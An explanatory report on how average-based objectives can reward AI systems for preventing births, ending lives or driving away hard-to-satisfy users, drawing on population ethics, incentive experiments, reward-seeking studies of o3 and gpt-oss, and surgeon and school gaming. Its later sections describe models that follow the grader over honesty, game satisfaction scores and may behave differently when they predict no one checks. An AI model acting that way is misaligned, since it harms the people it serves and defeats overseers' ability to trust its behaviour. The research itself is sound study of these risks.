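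Whichever version the designer chooses, it must apply only to people who have not yet been born. Suppose a living patient's remaining years have a 99 percent chance of scoring 80 points and a 1 percent chance of scoring −50. If only the bad possibility counted, the patient's death would raise the score by 0.5. The score avoids rewarding such deaths only if it counts the good in existing people's futures as well as the bad.

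### Frustrated preferences only

Christoph Fehige extended the asymmetry from lives to preferences. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that, other things being equal, not having a preference is as good as having a satisfied one, a view he called antifrustrationism. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

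Under antifrustrationism, a life can add nothing to an outcome except its frustrations. If the distance from 10 measures the frustration in each life, the four people at 9, 9, 9 and 5 have frustrations of 1, 1, 1 and 5, for a score of −8. Without the fourth person the score is −3, and without any of them it is zero. Preventing any of these births raises the score, and preventing the birth of the person who is hardest to satisfy raises it most. An average gives no reason to remove the last person, but antifrustrationism ranks an empty world above any world with an unmet wish.

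It is less obvious whether the doctrine also favours killing. People usually want to go on living, and they have plans and attachments that death would cut short. The frustration of all these preferences has to be weighed against what the person would suffer by living.

Suppose someone now has preferences worth 20 points, all of which would be frustrated if the person died. If the person lives, 15 of those points will be satisfied. The person will also form new preferences, of which 300 points will be satisfied and 30 frustrated. Living therefore leads to 35 points of frustration, 5 old and 30 new, while a painless death leads to 20. Death gets the better score, even though the person would have got nearly everything they wanted by living. The 300 points don't count in favour of living because, if the person died, the new preferences would never exist and so could not be frustrated.

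Ending a person's life raises this score whenever living would frustrate their future preferences more than it would help satisfy their current ones. If the person in the example faced 10 points of new frustration instead of 30, ending their life would no longer raise the score. So the people who are hardest to satisfy are again the most at risk. A defender can reply that the wish to live is far stronger than ordinary wishes. If it were worth 100 points in the example, death would score much worse than living. Counting the wish to live this heavily protects most adults, but it does little for infants or anyone else without a settled wish about the future.

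The protection also depends on recording what the dead wanted. If a system's score counts only the frustrations of living people, a person's death removes all of their frustrations from it. The system would then gain from the death of anyone who had an unsatisfied preference.

### Why neutrality is hard to make coherent

All five rules are meant to capture the idea that creating a good life is neutral. Broome shares this intuition, but his paper shows how hard it is to define "neutral".

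The simplest meaning of neutrality about adding a person is that the outcomes with and without that person are equally good. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child at wellbeing level 1, or the same child at level 2, with no effect on themselves. If having the child at either level is exactly as good as having no child, then having the child at level 1 must be exactly as good as having the child at level 2. But level 2 is plainly better. An objective that gives each outcome a number can therefore be neutral about adding a given person at no more than one level of wellbeing. It rewards the birth above that level and rewards preventing the birth below it.

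Another possible rule compares any two outcomes by looking only at the people who exist in both. This can produce a circular ranking, as the family with the second child shows. Suppose the family could also have no second child, which would leave the three existing people at 4, 4 and 5. This is worse than 4, 4, 6 and 1 because the first child has 5 instead of 6, but better than 4 for everyone because the first child has 5 instead of 4. Yet 4 for everyone is better than 4, 4, 6 and 1, since the same four people have more in total and share it equally. Each plan is worse than one of the others, so a system that kept switching to the better of two plans would cycle through all three, cancelling the second child's birth each time round.

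Broome finds a third meaning more promising, on which the two outcomes are not ranked. Critical-band utilitarianism achieves this by using a range of critical levels instead of one. An outcome is better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. If the range runs from zero upwards without limit, adding any good life makes the outcome neither better, worse, nor equally good. This avoids the contradiction, because two outcomes can both be unranked against a third while one of them is better than the other.

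The problem arises when an option combines a neutral addition with a bad one, because the neutral addition can cancel the bad one. Suppose there are two people at level 1, and an option adds one person at 3 and another at −1. The first addition is neutral and the second is bad, so adding both ought to be bad. Critical-band utilitarianism instead leaves adding both unranked against adding no one, because it is an improvement at a critical level of zero.

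The same thing can happen to people who already exist. Suppose two people are at 10, and an option lowers one of them to 5 while creating a third person at 6. With the same unlimited range, this option isn't worse than leaving things alone. Lowering an existing person from 10 to 5 while preventing the birth of someone who would have had 6 isn't worse either. A system required only to avoid definitely worse options could therefore harm existing people freely, as long as each harm came with a birth or the prevention of one.

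Broome is not sure that the problem lies in the theory. Adding two people at level 1 to the original pair shouldn't be bad, because each addition is neutral. But it gives the same total as adding people at 3 and −1, which should be bad. If populations of the same people with equal totals are equally good, the intuition is inconsistent. He still thinks critical-band utilitarianism is the best prospect, but expects the intuition will have to change.

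### Counting a loss only where the person exists

In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025), the philosopher Melinda Roberts restricts the claim that adding people is neutral. It holds only if no other available outcome would be better for the people added, though the condition can be looser. In the example of the couple, having no child is then as good as having a child at 2, and having the child at 1 is worse than either, so the contradiction disappears. Roberts accepts that adding a perfectly happy person can then make things worse, even if it is worse for nobody else, because that person could have been happier.

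Roberts's variabilism gives a reason for treating births this way. It holds that a loss matters only if the person exists in the outcome where they incur it. If a child who could have had 80 never exists, the loss has no weight. But if a child exists at −50 and could have never existed, the loss has full weight. A death also counts, because it is a loss to somebody who exists.

Meacham expresses a similar idea numerically in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*. A person's peak is the highest wellbeing they have in any available outcome, with nonexistence counted as zero. The harm in an outcome is the sum of the amounts by which the people in it fall short of their peaks, and the right option is the one with the least harm. For example, if one option gives two people 10 each and another gives them 15 and 0, the harms are 5 and 10, so the first option is right. Creating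 one person at +5 and another at −5 does 5 units of harm, all to the second person, while creating nobody does none.

In Parfit's example, a 14-year-old girl can have a child now or wait and have a child with a better life. Meacham also wants to explain why she should wait. If the two possible children count as different people, neither falls short of a peak and neither choice does any harm. Meacham therefore pairs people across outcomes, so that the later child stands in for the earlier one. With levels of 5 now and 10 later, having the child now does 5 units of harm. This objective would count the same kind of harm against an AI system that brought about a poor life, even if a different person would have lived the better one.

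When the same people exist in every option, their peaks are fixed, so minimising harm is the same as maximising the total. The rule then favours an early death only when it raises the total. The rule treats births very differently. Suppose the system can divide 100 units among ordinary people who are not yet born, each of whom would reach a peak of 30 points with the whole budget. Four people with equal shares would have 15 points each, a combined shortfall of 60. The combined shortfall is 17.6 for two people and zero for one. The best number of births is therefore one or none, and the best population under an average was also one.

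Under this rule, however, a harm-minimising system would do best by preventing the births of the people with the most to gain, who aren't necessarily the hardest to satisfy. In the earlier example with three ordinary people and one unresponsive person, the harm is 47.1. Preventing the unresponsive person's birth reduces it by 9.0, and preventing an ordinary person's birth reduces it by 20.7. An ordinary person could have had 30 points and has only 17, while the unresponsive person could never have had more than 10.

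Meacham discusses a small case of the same kind, with three possible futures. One has three people at 1, 2 and 3, another has the same three people at 2 each, and the third has nobody. In each populated future, someone is one point below the level they could have had, so only the empty future involves no harm. Real allocation problems nearly always have this form, since someone could always have had a larger share.

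### Limits on what counts as a complaint

Philosophers use the term "the problem of improvable life avoidance" for cases where a person with a good life counts against an outcome merely because the life could have been better. One response is to restrict which shortfalls a person can reasonably complain about. In *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026) use cases like these to examine two theories of this type.

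| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: Anne | 1 | 10 | −2,000 |
| First case: Bob | never born | 10 | 1,000 |
| Second case: Ella | −9 | 1 | −10 |
| Second case: Fred | never born | 1 | 1,000 |

In the first case, from Jacob Ross, the harms under options 1, 2 and 3 are 9, 990 and 2,010. Minimising harm requires option 1, although option 2 is better for Anne and gives Bob a good life. Bob's shortfall of 990 exists only because option 3 is available, and that option would put Anne through torment.

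Under Michael McDermott's theory, a person can object to an option only if some alternative would be better for that person and do less harm overall. The alternative that would be better for Bob does more harm, so he can't object to option 2, and it is permissible. Joe Horton's theory adds further conditions, including that nobody can reasonably object to the alternative. Under his theory, option 2 is the only permissible choice.

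Both theories fail in the second case. Option 1 creates only Ella and gives her a bad life, while option 2 would give Ella and Fred good lives. On McDermott's test, Ella can't object to option 1 because her better alternative leaves Fred 999 points short. Fred can object to option 2, and Ella can object to option 3, so the test permits only option 1. Horton's theory also permits option 1. A system with either objective could therefore choose option 1 over option 2.

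Campbell and Kaczmarek prove that if Fred is replaced with an enormous number of people in the same position, any theory of this family must give up one of three judgments or conclude that every available option is wrong. The first judgment is that option 1 is wrong, which avoids the sadistic result. The second is that option 2 is wrong, which avoids leaving all those people 999 points short. The third is that option 3 is not compulsory. Option 3 gives Ella an even worse life than option 1, and nobody would have to choose it over option 1 if those were the only two options, so it would be strange if adding option 2 made it compulsory.

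They suggest that allowing the enormous shortfall may be the least bad choice. A designer who chose it would give people who will exist anyway absolute priority over people whose existence depends on the decision, as long as the latter have good lives. In another of their cases, one option gives Josie 101 points and any number of new people 1 each, while the other gives everyone 99. The priority rule picks the first option, so each new person gets 98 fewer points so that Josie can have two more. A system following this rule would gain nothing more by preventing the new people's births, but it would have almost no reason to serve them well, even though there is nothing wrong with them.

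### Averaging over the people a choice affects

Nebel argues that a form of averaging captures neutrality better than theories that can leave two populations unranked because they differ in size, such as critical-band utilitarianism. Broome had rejected the ordinary average because it favours creating anyone who would be above average, even if no existing person benefits. He suspected that economists like averages because they want to make people better off without wanting more people, and that the average does not serve this aim.

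Nebel's revised rule leaves out everyone whose wellbeing is the same in all the available options. This excludes the ancient Egyptians, since no choice today affects them. If a couple can have two children, three or none, and nobody else is affected, only the possible children count. Two children with a wellbeing of 10 each have the same average as three with a wellbeing of 10 each. The option with no children has no average, because there is nobody to average over, so the rule gives no reason for or against having children.

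Bad lives need separate treatment because adding one can raise an ordinary average. Nebel suggests that an outcome with a negative average should always rank below an outcome whose average isn't negative, and that two outcomes with negative averages should be compared by their totals. Under this rule, adding people at −9 to a world with one person at −10 makes the outcome worse, even though the average rises.

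Nebel's rule can allow a series of steps that leaves the existing people much worse off. Suppose they have a welfare level of 100, and a system can add a much larger group at 1 without affecting them. The rule permits this. If the system can then put everyone at 2, the rule requires it to, because everyone is now affected and the average is below 2. Together, the two steps take the original people from 100 to 2. Nebel calls this undesirable but not implausible, because each step on its own fits his intuitions.

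Nebel's rule is weak on removal because it distinguishes people a choice affects from people it doesn't. Take three people at 9 and a possible fourth at 5. If the fourth person's birth leaves the others unchanged, the rule is neutral about it. If the birth lowers one of the others by a hundredth of a point, the rule compares that person's 9 without the birth to the average of that person and the fourth with it, which is just under 7. The average also falls to about 7 if the birth raises that person by a hundredth of a point. In a service with a shared budget, nearly every admission affects everyone at least slightly, so the rule would reward turning away a below-average person almost exactly as the ordinary average does.

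## Judging whether a learning system would act on the incentive

An objective may reward removing someone without the system learning to do it. A hospital's scheduling program might score better if a difficult patient went elsewhere, yet learn only to fill tomorrow's appointments and treat that patient like any other. It might also book the patient so badly that they give up, without the reward having influenced its bookings. A designer who has calculated that removal would raise the score still has to judge whether the system is likely to learn to remove people, ignore the incentive, or drive people away by accident.

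The calculation shows that an incentive is present, but not whether training would reveal it or whether the system would pursue it. Good behaviour is weak evidence on either question, because a system may lack the ability or training time to act on a revealed incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests simple enough that a learner should act on any incentive its training reveals.

### How far ahead the training counts

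Suppose a system serving people at 9, 9, 9 and 5 can drive the fourth person away by serving them at 1 for a day. The average that day is 7 instead of 8, and on every later day it is 9. Over two days, the daily averages add up to 16 whether the person is driven away or kept at 5. Over three days, they add up to 25 if the person is driven away and 24 if not. If training counts only the same day's average, the system has no reason to drive the person away. The incentive is still present but hidden, and a change to the training method could expose it.

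One of the tests has the same structure but involves no people. A program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating subtracts half a point immediately and adds a full point in the next round, so a program that always cooperates does better in the long run. But training counts only the current round, so a program that behaves as its designers intend will defect every time. Cooperation is the warning sign because the program is giving up points now to improve its future circumstances.

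Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The points for each choice stayed the same, but many of the programs learned to cooperate when the population was large and copying was frequent. A second test, in which a program could make a later quantity easier to predict by predicting badly now, gave a similar result.

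Companies may run an outer loop of this kind without thinking of it as training. Suppose a company tries two versions of a support chatbot on 100 customers each and keeps the version whose remaining customers have the higher average satisfaction a month later. In each group, 80 customers have a satisfaction score of 8 and 20 have a score of 4. The first version loses no customers, so its average is 7.2. The second drives away ten of the customers with a score of 4, which raises its average to about 7.6. The company keeps the second version, even though neither chatbot learned to consider effects beyond the current conversation.

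A learning system can reveal the incentive without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past results, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even though it counted only immediate points. The program usually repeated its last action, so most of its records of cooperating came from rounds that followed cooperation, when points were higher whatever it did. It mistakenly attributed the higher points to cooperating. This happened only from a particular starting point, and otherwise the program always learned to defect. Still, a service could make the same mistake. If a curt chatbot has already driven off its difficult customers, its records will show high satisfaction whenever it is curt.

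Krueger and colleagues also tested a safeguard, context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. If a learner gives up points to improve its surroundings, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage when the outer loop selects the best scorers. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with copying after every round, where cooperation still reached 20 percent in some cases.

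### The simulated news service

An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news recommender that can cause two such shifts. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. When a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page and tries to predict what the user will click. Users become more or less likely to return depending on how much their type likes that article. Seeing an article also increases their interest in its topic. The recommender can therefore raise its accuracy by changing who visits and by changing users' tastes, the latter being what Carroll and colleagues feared.

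The experiment used 20 recommenders at a time over 20 trials, comparing matched runs with and without the outer loop to look for a revealed incentive. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but the user base and users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps, but that alone is not evidence of a revealed incentive, because the researchers had built the effect on loyalty into the simulation.

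At the same level of accuracy, the outer loop also caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 percent, and less when it was below. The 60 percent threshold is specific to this simulation, and the results depended on the user types starting out about equally common and on loyalty changing faster than interests. But the pattern suggests that a weak prototype could pass a test that a more capable version of the same system would fail.

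Here, context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or size of the shifts when combined with the outer loop, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method doesn't suit this setting. Once the copies of the news service have developed different audiences, the best recommendations differ too, so what a learner has learned in one copy doesn't fit the next. A real company that rotated chatbots between groups of customers might have the same trouble.

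### Losing people by neglect

Hiding an incentive from a learning system can still leave the behaviour happening as a side effect. The clearest examples come from research on services that retrain on data from their own users. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) simulates a service with two groups of 1,000 users each. In every round, the service fits a simple classifier that minimises average error over its current users. Users then leave in proportion to the errors their group experiences, and another 1,000 join each group.

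At first one classifier serves both groups well. Then chance leaves one group with slightly less data, and the next classifier fits the other group slightly better. The group with less data loses more users, so it has even less influence on the classifier after that. Hashimoto and colleagues call this process disparity amplification. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data comes from that group. The groups that Saig and Rosenfeld studied also shrank when the system served them badly, but one group had to be badly served from the start, whereas retraining can produce the same outcome even when both groups are well served at first.

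"Almost none" refers to the group's share of the data, because newcomers keep arriving. Each group settles at the size where departures match arrivals, which is the number of arrivals divided by the error rate. The best rule for one group is wrong half the time for the other, so if each group has 1,000 arrivals per round, the badly served group would settle at 2,000 users. A group with a 1 percent error rate would settle at 100,000. The badly served group would then make up only 2 percent of users, even though it had doubled in size since the start.

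A simpler example shows why an even balance may not last. Suppose a service must give everyone the same number. One group wants 1, the other wants −1, and a user's error is the squared distance between the number they get and the number they want. With equal groups, 0 minimizes the average error, and both groups have an error of 1. If the split becomes 60 to 40, the best number is 0.2, which gives the larger group an error of 0.64 and the smaller group 1.44. If the share of users who stay falls exponentially with error, 53 percent of the larger group stays and 24 percent of the smaller group. Adding equal numbers of newcomers to each group slows the shift toward the larger group but doesn't stop it.

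Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the even balance is unstable in this case, so any disturbance eventually leads away from it. If error is the plain distance instead of the squared distance, the best number jumps to the larger group's preference as soon as the split is uneven. The balance is then unstable under any pattern of retention, even one where people tolerate large errors before leaving.

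The classifiers in these examples don't plan ahead or benefit from the departures they cause. Each round's classifier is the best one for that round's users. Training doesn't expose it to the incentive to remove people, but the badly served group still shrinks, so shortening the period over which training counts results would not help.

### Giving large errors more weight

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation as a remedy. It minimises the highest average error that any reweighting of the users could produce, within a limit on the reweighting, rather than the average error over the actual users. The designer sets the limit by choosing the smallest share of users that a group might make up, such as 20 percent. The highest average error is then an upper bound on the average error of every group at least that large. The designer doesn't need to know which groups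 exist or who belongs to them, which matters for services that don't collect such information.

In practice, training ignores errors below a threshold and squares the excess of larger errors over it. With a threshold of 0.5, a user with an error of 0.3 adds nothing, one with 0.9 adds 0.16, and one with 1.3 adds 0.64. In the simulation with two groups, the smaller group's accuracy stayed at about 80 percent with this method, whereas under ordinary training it fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs.

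Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people. They trained autocomplete systems on about 366,000 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions, and asked online workers to copy out tweets with the systems' help. In 1,000 responses, workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. For the minority dialect, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with slightly lower figures for the majority dialect. Because the researchers simulated the long-run effects from what workers said they would do, the experiment is better evidence for a link between poor service and wanting to leave than for any forecast of how a real user base would change.

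With this method, a few corrupted or malicious examples with large errors can look like a neglected minority, and training will then put heavy weight on fitting them. Hashimoto and colleagues also call their approach unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered historical discrimination.

Robust training, though a remedy for neglect, could also make removal more attractive in a system whose training gives credit for departures, much as the maximin score did. Suppose eight users have errors of 0.3 and two have errors of 0.9. If those two left, the average error would fall from 0.42 to 0.30. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the quantity that robust training reduces would fall to zero, because only their errors exceed the threshold. This does no harm in the simulation, where the classifier gets no credit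 for departures.

### When both groups stay

A fairness rule can fail to stop the loss if it equalises the wrong thing. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, study two groups whose members stay or leave depending on how the system treats them. They assume that as one group's share of users grows, it gets better decisions and the other group gets worse ones. They prove that, under this assumption, once a group's share of users starts to fall from its share of arrivals, it keeps falling.

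Three common fairness rules don't prevent this when people leave because of errors: using the same cutoff for both groups, equalising their false positive rates, and equalising their rates of positive decisions. In simulations under these rules, one group came to dominate even in some cases where more newcomers were joining the other. Equalising the average error does work, because both groups then lose the same fraction of members and their sizes stay in proportion to their arrivals. If people left because of rejections instead, as loan applicants might, the designer would have to equalise rejection rates. Zhang and colleagues also give a method for finding the right rule when several factors drive departures, but it requires a model of why people leave.

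Equalising errors makes service worse for other groups when one group is harder to serve. If the system can't get that group's error rate below 20 percent, the rule requires the same error rate for everyone else. A designer might reasonably accept somewhat unequal service if the difference was too small to drive many people away.

Some systems can keep both groups without any such rule. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, model a recommender with popular-taste and niche-taste users. The recommender adapts quickly, while users slowly visit more often if it classifies them correctly and less often if it doesn't. Both groups stay if their typical features differ enough that one rule can recognise both. If the features overlap, there is a threshold for the popular-taste share of users. Above it, niche users visit less and less, and under further conditions they eventually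 disappear. When both groups visit equally often, the threshold is

*m* / (*m* + *c*)

where *m* measures the strength of the niche group's typical features and *c* measures their overlap with the other group's. More overlap lowers the threshold. In the main simulation it was 0.35, so the service lost its niche users even when the two groups were the same size. With a popular-taste share of 0.25, it kept both.

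The threshold can also move as people's visiting habits change. In one run with equal groups, the threshold began at 0.532 and both groups visited more at first. It then fell to 0.49, below the popular group's share, and the niche users began to leave, which an evaluation that ended early would have missed.

Shashidhar and colleagues also analyse about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. They count a user as lost after 30 days without an interaction. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. Users who left had also tended to click items further down the list, which suggests the recommendations fitted them poorly. But niche listeners might leave for other reasons, such as too little niche music in the catalogue. The researchers fitted their model to the data, and the niche group also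 left in its simulation. The model is therefore consistent with the platform's losses, but this doesn't establish what caused them.

Departure figures alone can't show whether a system neglects hard-to-satisfy people or benefits from driving them away. The news experiment suggests that a developer could distinguish the two by training one version that gets credit for later changes in the user base and another that doesn't, then comparing how many users each loses at the same level of accuracy. Departures common to both would point to neglect, and extra departures in the first would point to a revealed incentive to drive people away.

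### What reward training can strengthen

Unlike these simple learners, a language model that manages customers or patients may have been trained with reinforcement learning on many unrelated tasks, and it can reason about consequences it never encountered in training.

Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that tends to come with high reward more common, even when the reward doesn't depend on that behaviour. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a small experiment that rewards a model only for the quality of its actions, while a separate trait is correlated with quality. The trait becomes more common when the correlation is positive and less common when it is negative. It can't spread if no available action displays it.

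A model that never drove anyone away during training would therefore get no direct push towards doing so. Partial versions of the behaviour are easier to imagine. If short answers tended to earn higher ratings, training could strengthen a habit of brushing off people with complicated problems, even if the model was never rewarded for driving them away. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could use such measurements to check whether the habit was growing, and why, before it affected many customers.

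Training can directly strengthen a behaviour even if the model has no information about its score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking (taking unintended actions that earn high reward) from reward-seeking (reasoning about what would earn reward and acting on the answer). A game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to collect points was reward-hacking, though it had no concept of reward. A model that considers cheating on a programming test but doesn't, because it concludes that a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

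If a reward-seeking model believed that its grader averaged satisfaction over current customers, it could in principle infer that losing the least satisfied ones would raise its score, even if it had never seen this happen.

### Whether models seek reward

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and the company's leaders prefer the opposite, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows whose preferences the model follows.

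The researchers put information about the grader's preferences into the model's training documents because a model that read it in its instructions might suspect a test. The documents also describe someone whose preferences conflict with the grader's, since a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or company leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

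They then applied it to saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 coding evaluations that measured stylistic choices, the model's tendency to follow the grader also increased during training, though the strength of the trend varied by evaluation.

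Training that rewarded cheating on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. A model that learns to exploit loopholes in a company's satisfaction score may likewise become more responsive to the company's scoring in general.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader wants works on many different tasks. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model, in which training on a diverse enough set of tasks can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

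In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the same measurement on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This course project tested only one model, so it can't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that models will develop motivations of this general kind, partly because some training techniques can help a model with the intended motivations score nearly as well.

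The o3 findings also come from programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. Choosing between a promise and a finished program is quite different from deciding which patients to keep. The results make it plausible that a capable model would treat people differently based on how it thought it was being scored, but they don't measure how often it would exclude someone.

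A reward-seeking model might also keep difficult customers if it predicted that its operators would check for lost customers and penalise each loss. In testing, it could behave just like a model whose goal was to serve those customers. The two might behave differently only when the reward-seeking model predicted that no one would check.

The contrastive method could test for this. One copy of a model would learn that its grader averages satisfaction over current customers, while the company's leaders want to keep every customer. The other would learn that the grader penalises every departure, while the leaders care only about the current average. Both copies would run the same simulated service, with some unresponsive and some high-upkeep customers. If the first copy lost more of these customers, its beliefs about the grader would probably be the cause, because neglect that didn't depend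 on those beliefs would affect both copies equally.

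## What institutions did when they were scored on averages

Hospitals, schools and job-training centres have for decades been scored on average results for the people they serve. Their staff usually know what raises the score, and many can influence who is counted. Their behaviour is therefore fairly direct evidence of how agents act when they understand the incentive, which the simple learners in Krueger's experiments did not.

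### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing the death rate among each hospital's heart bypass patients, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Supporters expected these report cards to help patients find good surgeons and push the others to improve. But the death rate covers only people who have the operation, and most bypasses are planned in advance, so a surgeon can lower the rate by declining the patients most likely to die.

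Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared the two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. They used claims from Medicare, the federal insurance for older Americans, covering about 1.8 million heart attack patients and nearly a million bypass patients. They judged how ill patients had been by hospital spending on them in the year before.

| Average hospital spending in the year before | 1990 → 1994, New York and Pennsylvania | 1990 → 1994, all other states |
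|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | $4,850 → $4,511 | $3,657 → $3,660 |
| Heart attack patients | $3,110 → $3,373 | $2,660 → $2,910 |

Hospitals have little say over which heart attack patients they admit, because heart attacks are emergencies. These patients' earlier costs rose at similar rates everywhere. Bypass patients became healthier in the states with report cards and stayed about the same elsewhere. After allowing for other differences between hospitals and states, Dranove and colleagues estimate that report cards made the average bypass patient 4 to 5 percent less ill, as measured by earlier costs.

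Surgery got better by the published score. Deaths within a year of a bypass fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, and earlier studies of New York had credited the report cards with dramatic improvements in care. Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Deaths in that group did not fall and may have risen slightly. People who had been in hospital the year before did clearly worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent, and their repeat heart attacks rose by roughly half a point, from 5.5 percent.

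The extra bypasses performed after the report cards appeared all went to healthier patients. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, an alternative procedure that these report cards did not score, so the caution seems to have spread beyond bypass surgery. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier bypass candidates, though other surveys found little effect on decisions.

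Some of the change was useful, because sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which were probably more skilled at treating them. The study covers at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues accept that report cards might do more good over a longer period, as hospitals improve. When they used only three neighbouring states for comparison, the rise in costs was no longer statistically significant, but the harm to sicker patients remained large.

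Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) reports that later work by Chen and Meinecke also linked publication of the scores to surgeons selecting patients, as well as to better care. It adds that publication makes this selection harder to measure, because patients start choosing surgeons while surgeons are choosing patients.

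### What risk adjustment can and can't do

New York and Pennsylvania had tried to prevent this by publishing risk-adjusted death rates, which compare each surgeon's results with what a statistical model predicts for patients like theirs. A surgeon who takes difficult cases has a higher predicted death rate, so taking them should not make the surgeon look worse.

Risk adjustment changes the removal threshold from the average to a separate prediction for each person. Suppose the model predicts 9, 9, 9 and 4 for the four people at 9, 9, 9 and 5. The fourth person is one point above their prediction, so losing them would lower the adjusted score. If the model had predicted 6 for that person, they would be one point below their prediction, and removing them would still raise the score.

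Surgeons can exploit errors of this kind because they often have information that the model doesn't include. Suppose the model gives two diabetic patients the same 4 percent chance of dying, while a surgeon who examines them can tell that the true figures are 2 and 8 percent. Accepting only the lower-risk patient improves the adjusted score.

Dranove and colleagues give two more reasons to avoid sick patients, even if surgeons know nothing about a patient's risk beyond what the score adjusts for. Skill probably makes more difference with the sickest patients, so a weak surgeon who operates only on healthy people can look almost as good as a strong one. Results for sick patients also vary more. Report cards often rest on small samples, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few lucky survivals do much less to help it.

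Risk adjustment has another gap when people share a budget, because it adjusts for how well people are likely to do but doesn't compensate a service for what they cost. The high-upkeep person in the earlier example has 12 points of satisfaction, the same as everyone else, so an accurate model would predict 12 for all four people and the adjusted score would be zero. Without that person, the other three would reach 17.3 each, and the score would rise to 5.3 unless the designer also changed the predictions to allow for the extra resources.

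### Schools before a test

Florida schools had a similar incentive when the state rewarded them for their overall test results, since a suspended pupil could miss the test. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) describes how the economist David Figlio looked for signs of this in four years of records from 504 schools. He compared the punishments in 41,803 incidents in which a school had suspended two pupils. In 60 percent of these incidents, one pupil was suspended for longer than the other.

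Among pupils involved in the same incident, schools punished low performers more harshly than high performers all year round, but the gap grew substantially in the testing period. Because the comparison is within incidents, a general rise in bad behaviour before tests can't easily explain the wider gap. The pupils' roles in an incident may have differed, but that would explain the change only if those differences also changed around test dates. The comparison doesn't show what head teachers intended, but the timing is hard to explain unless the tests influenced them.

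A state spokeswoman replied that the tactic would no longer work, because since 2002 Florida had rewarded improvement instead of overall performance. Whether that is right depends on how a state measures improvement. If it subtracts last year's average from this year's, a school can still show a gain by keeping out its lowest scorers, though it would have to keep out even more pupils to show another gain next year. If the state instead measures each pupil's own progress, a school benefits from low scorers who learn quickly. But it still has an incentive to keep out pupils who learn slowly, because they lower its average progress.

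### Caseworkers who chose the hardest cases

Job training in the United States is the best counterexample. From the early 1980s until 2000, the Job Training Partnership Act paid for courses at about 620 local centres. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, explain that the programme set aside 6 percent of its budget to reward centres that performed well and to help those that missed their targets. The first measures included the share of trainees who found work, their average wage, and the cost per job found. The cost measure made trainees who needed expensive help especially unattractive to centres. Officials dropped it in 1990 because many people believed it was pushing centres towards quick job-search help and away from long courses.

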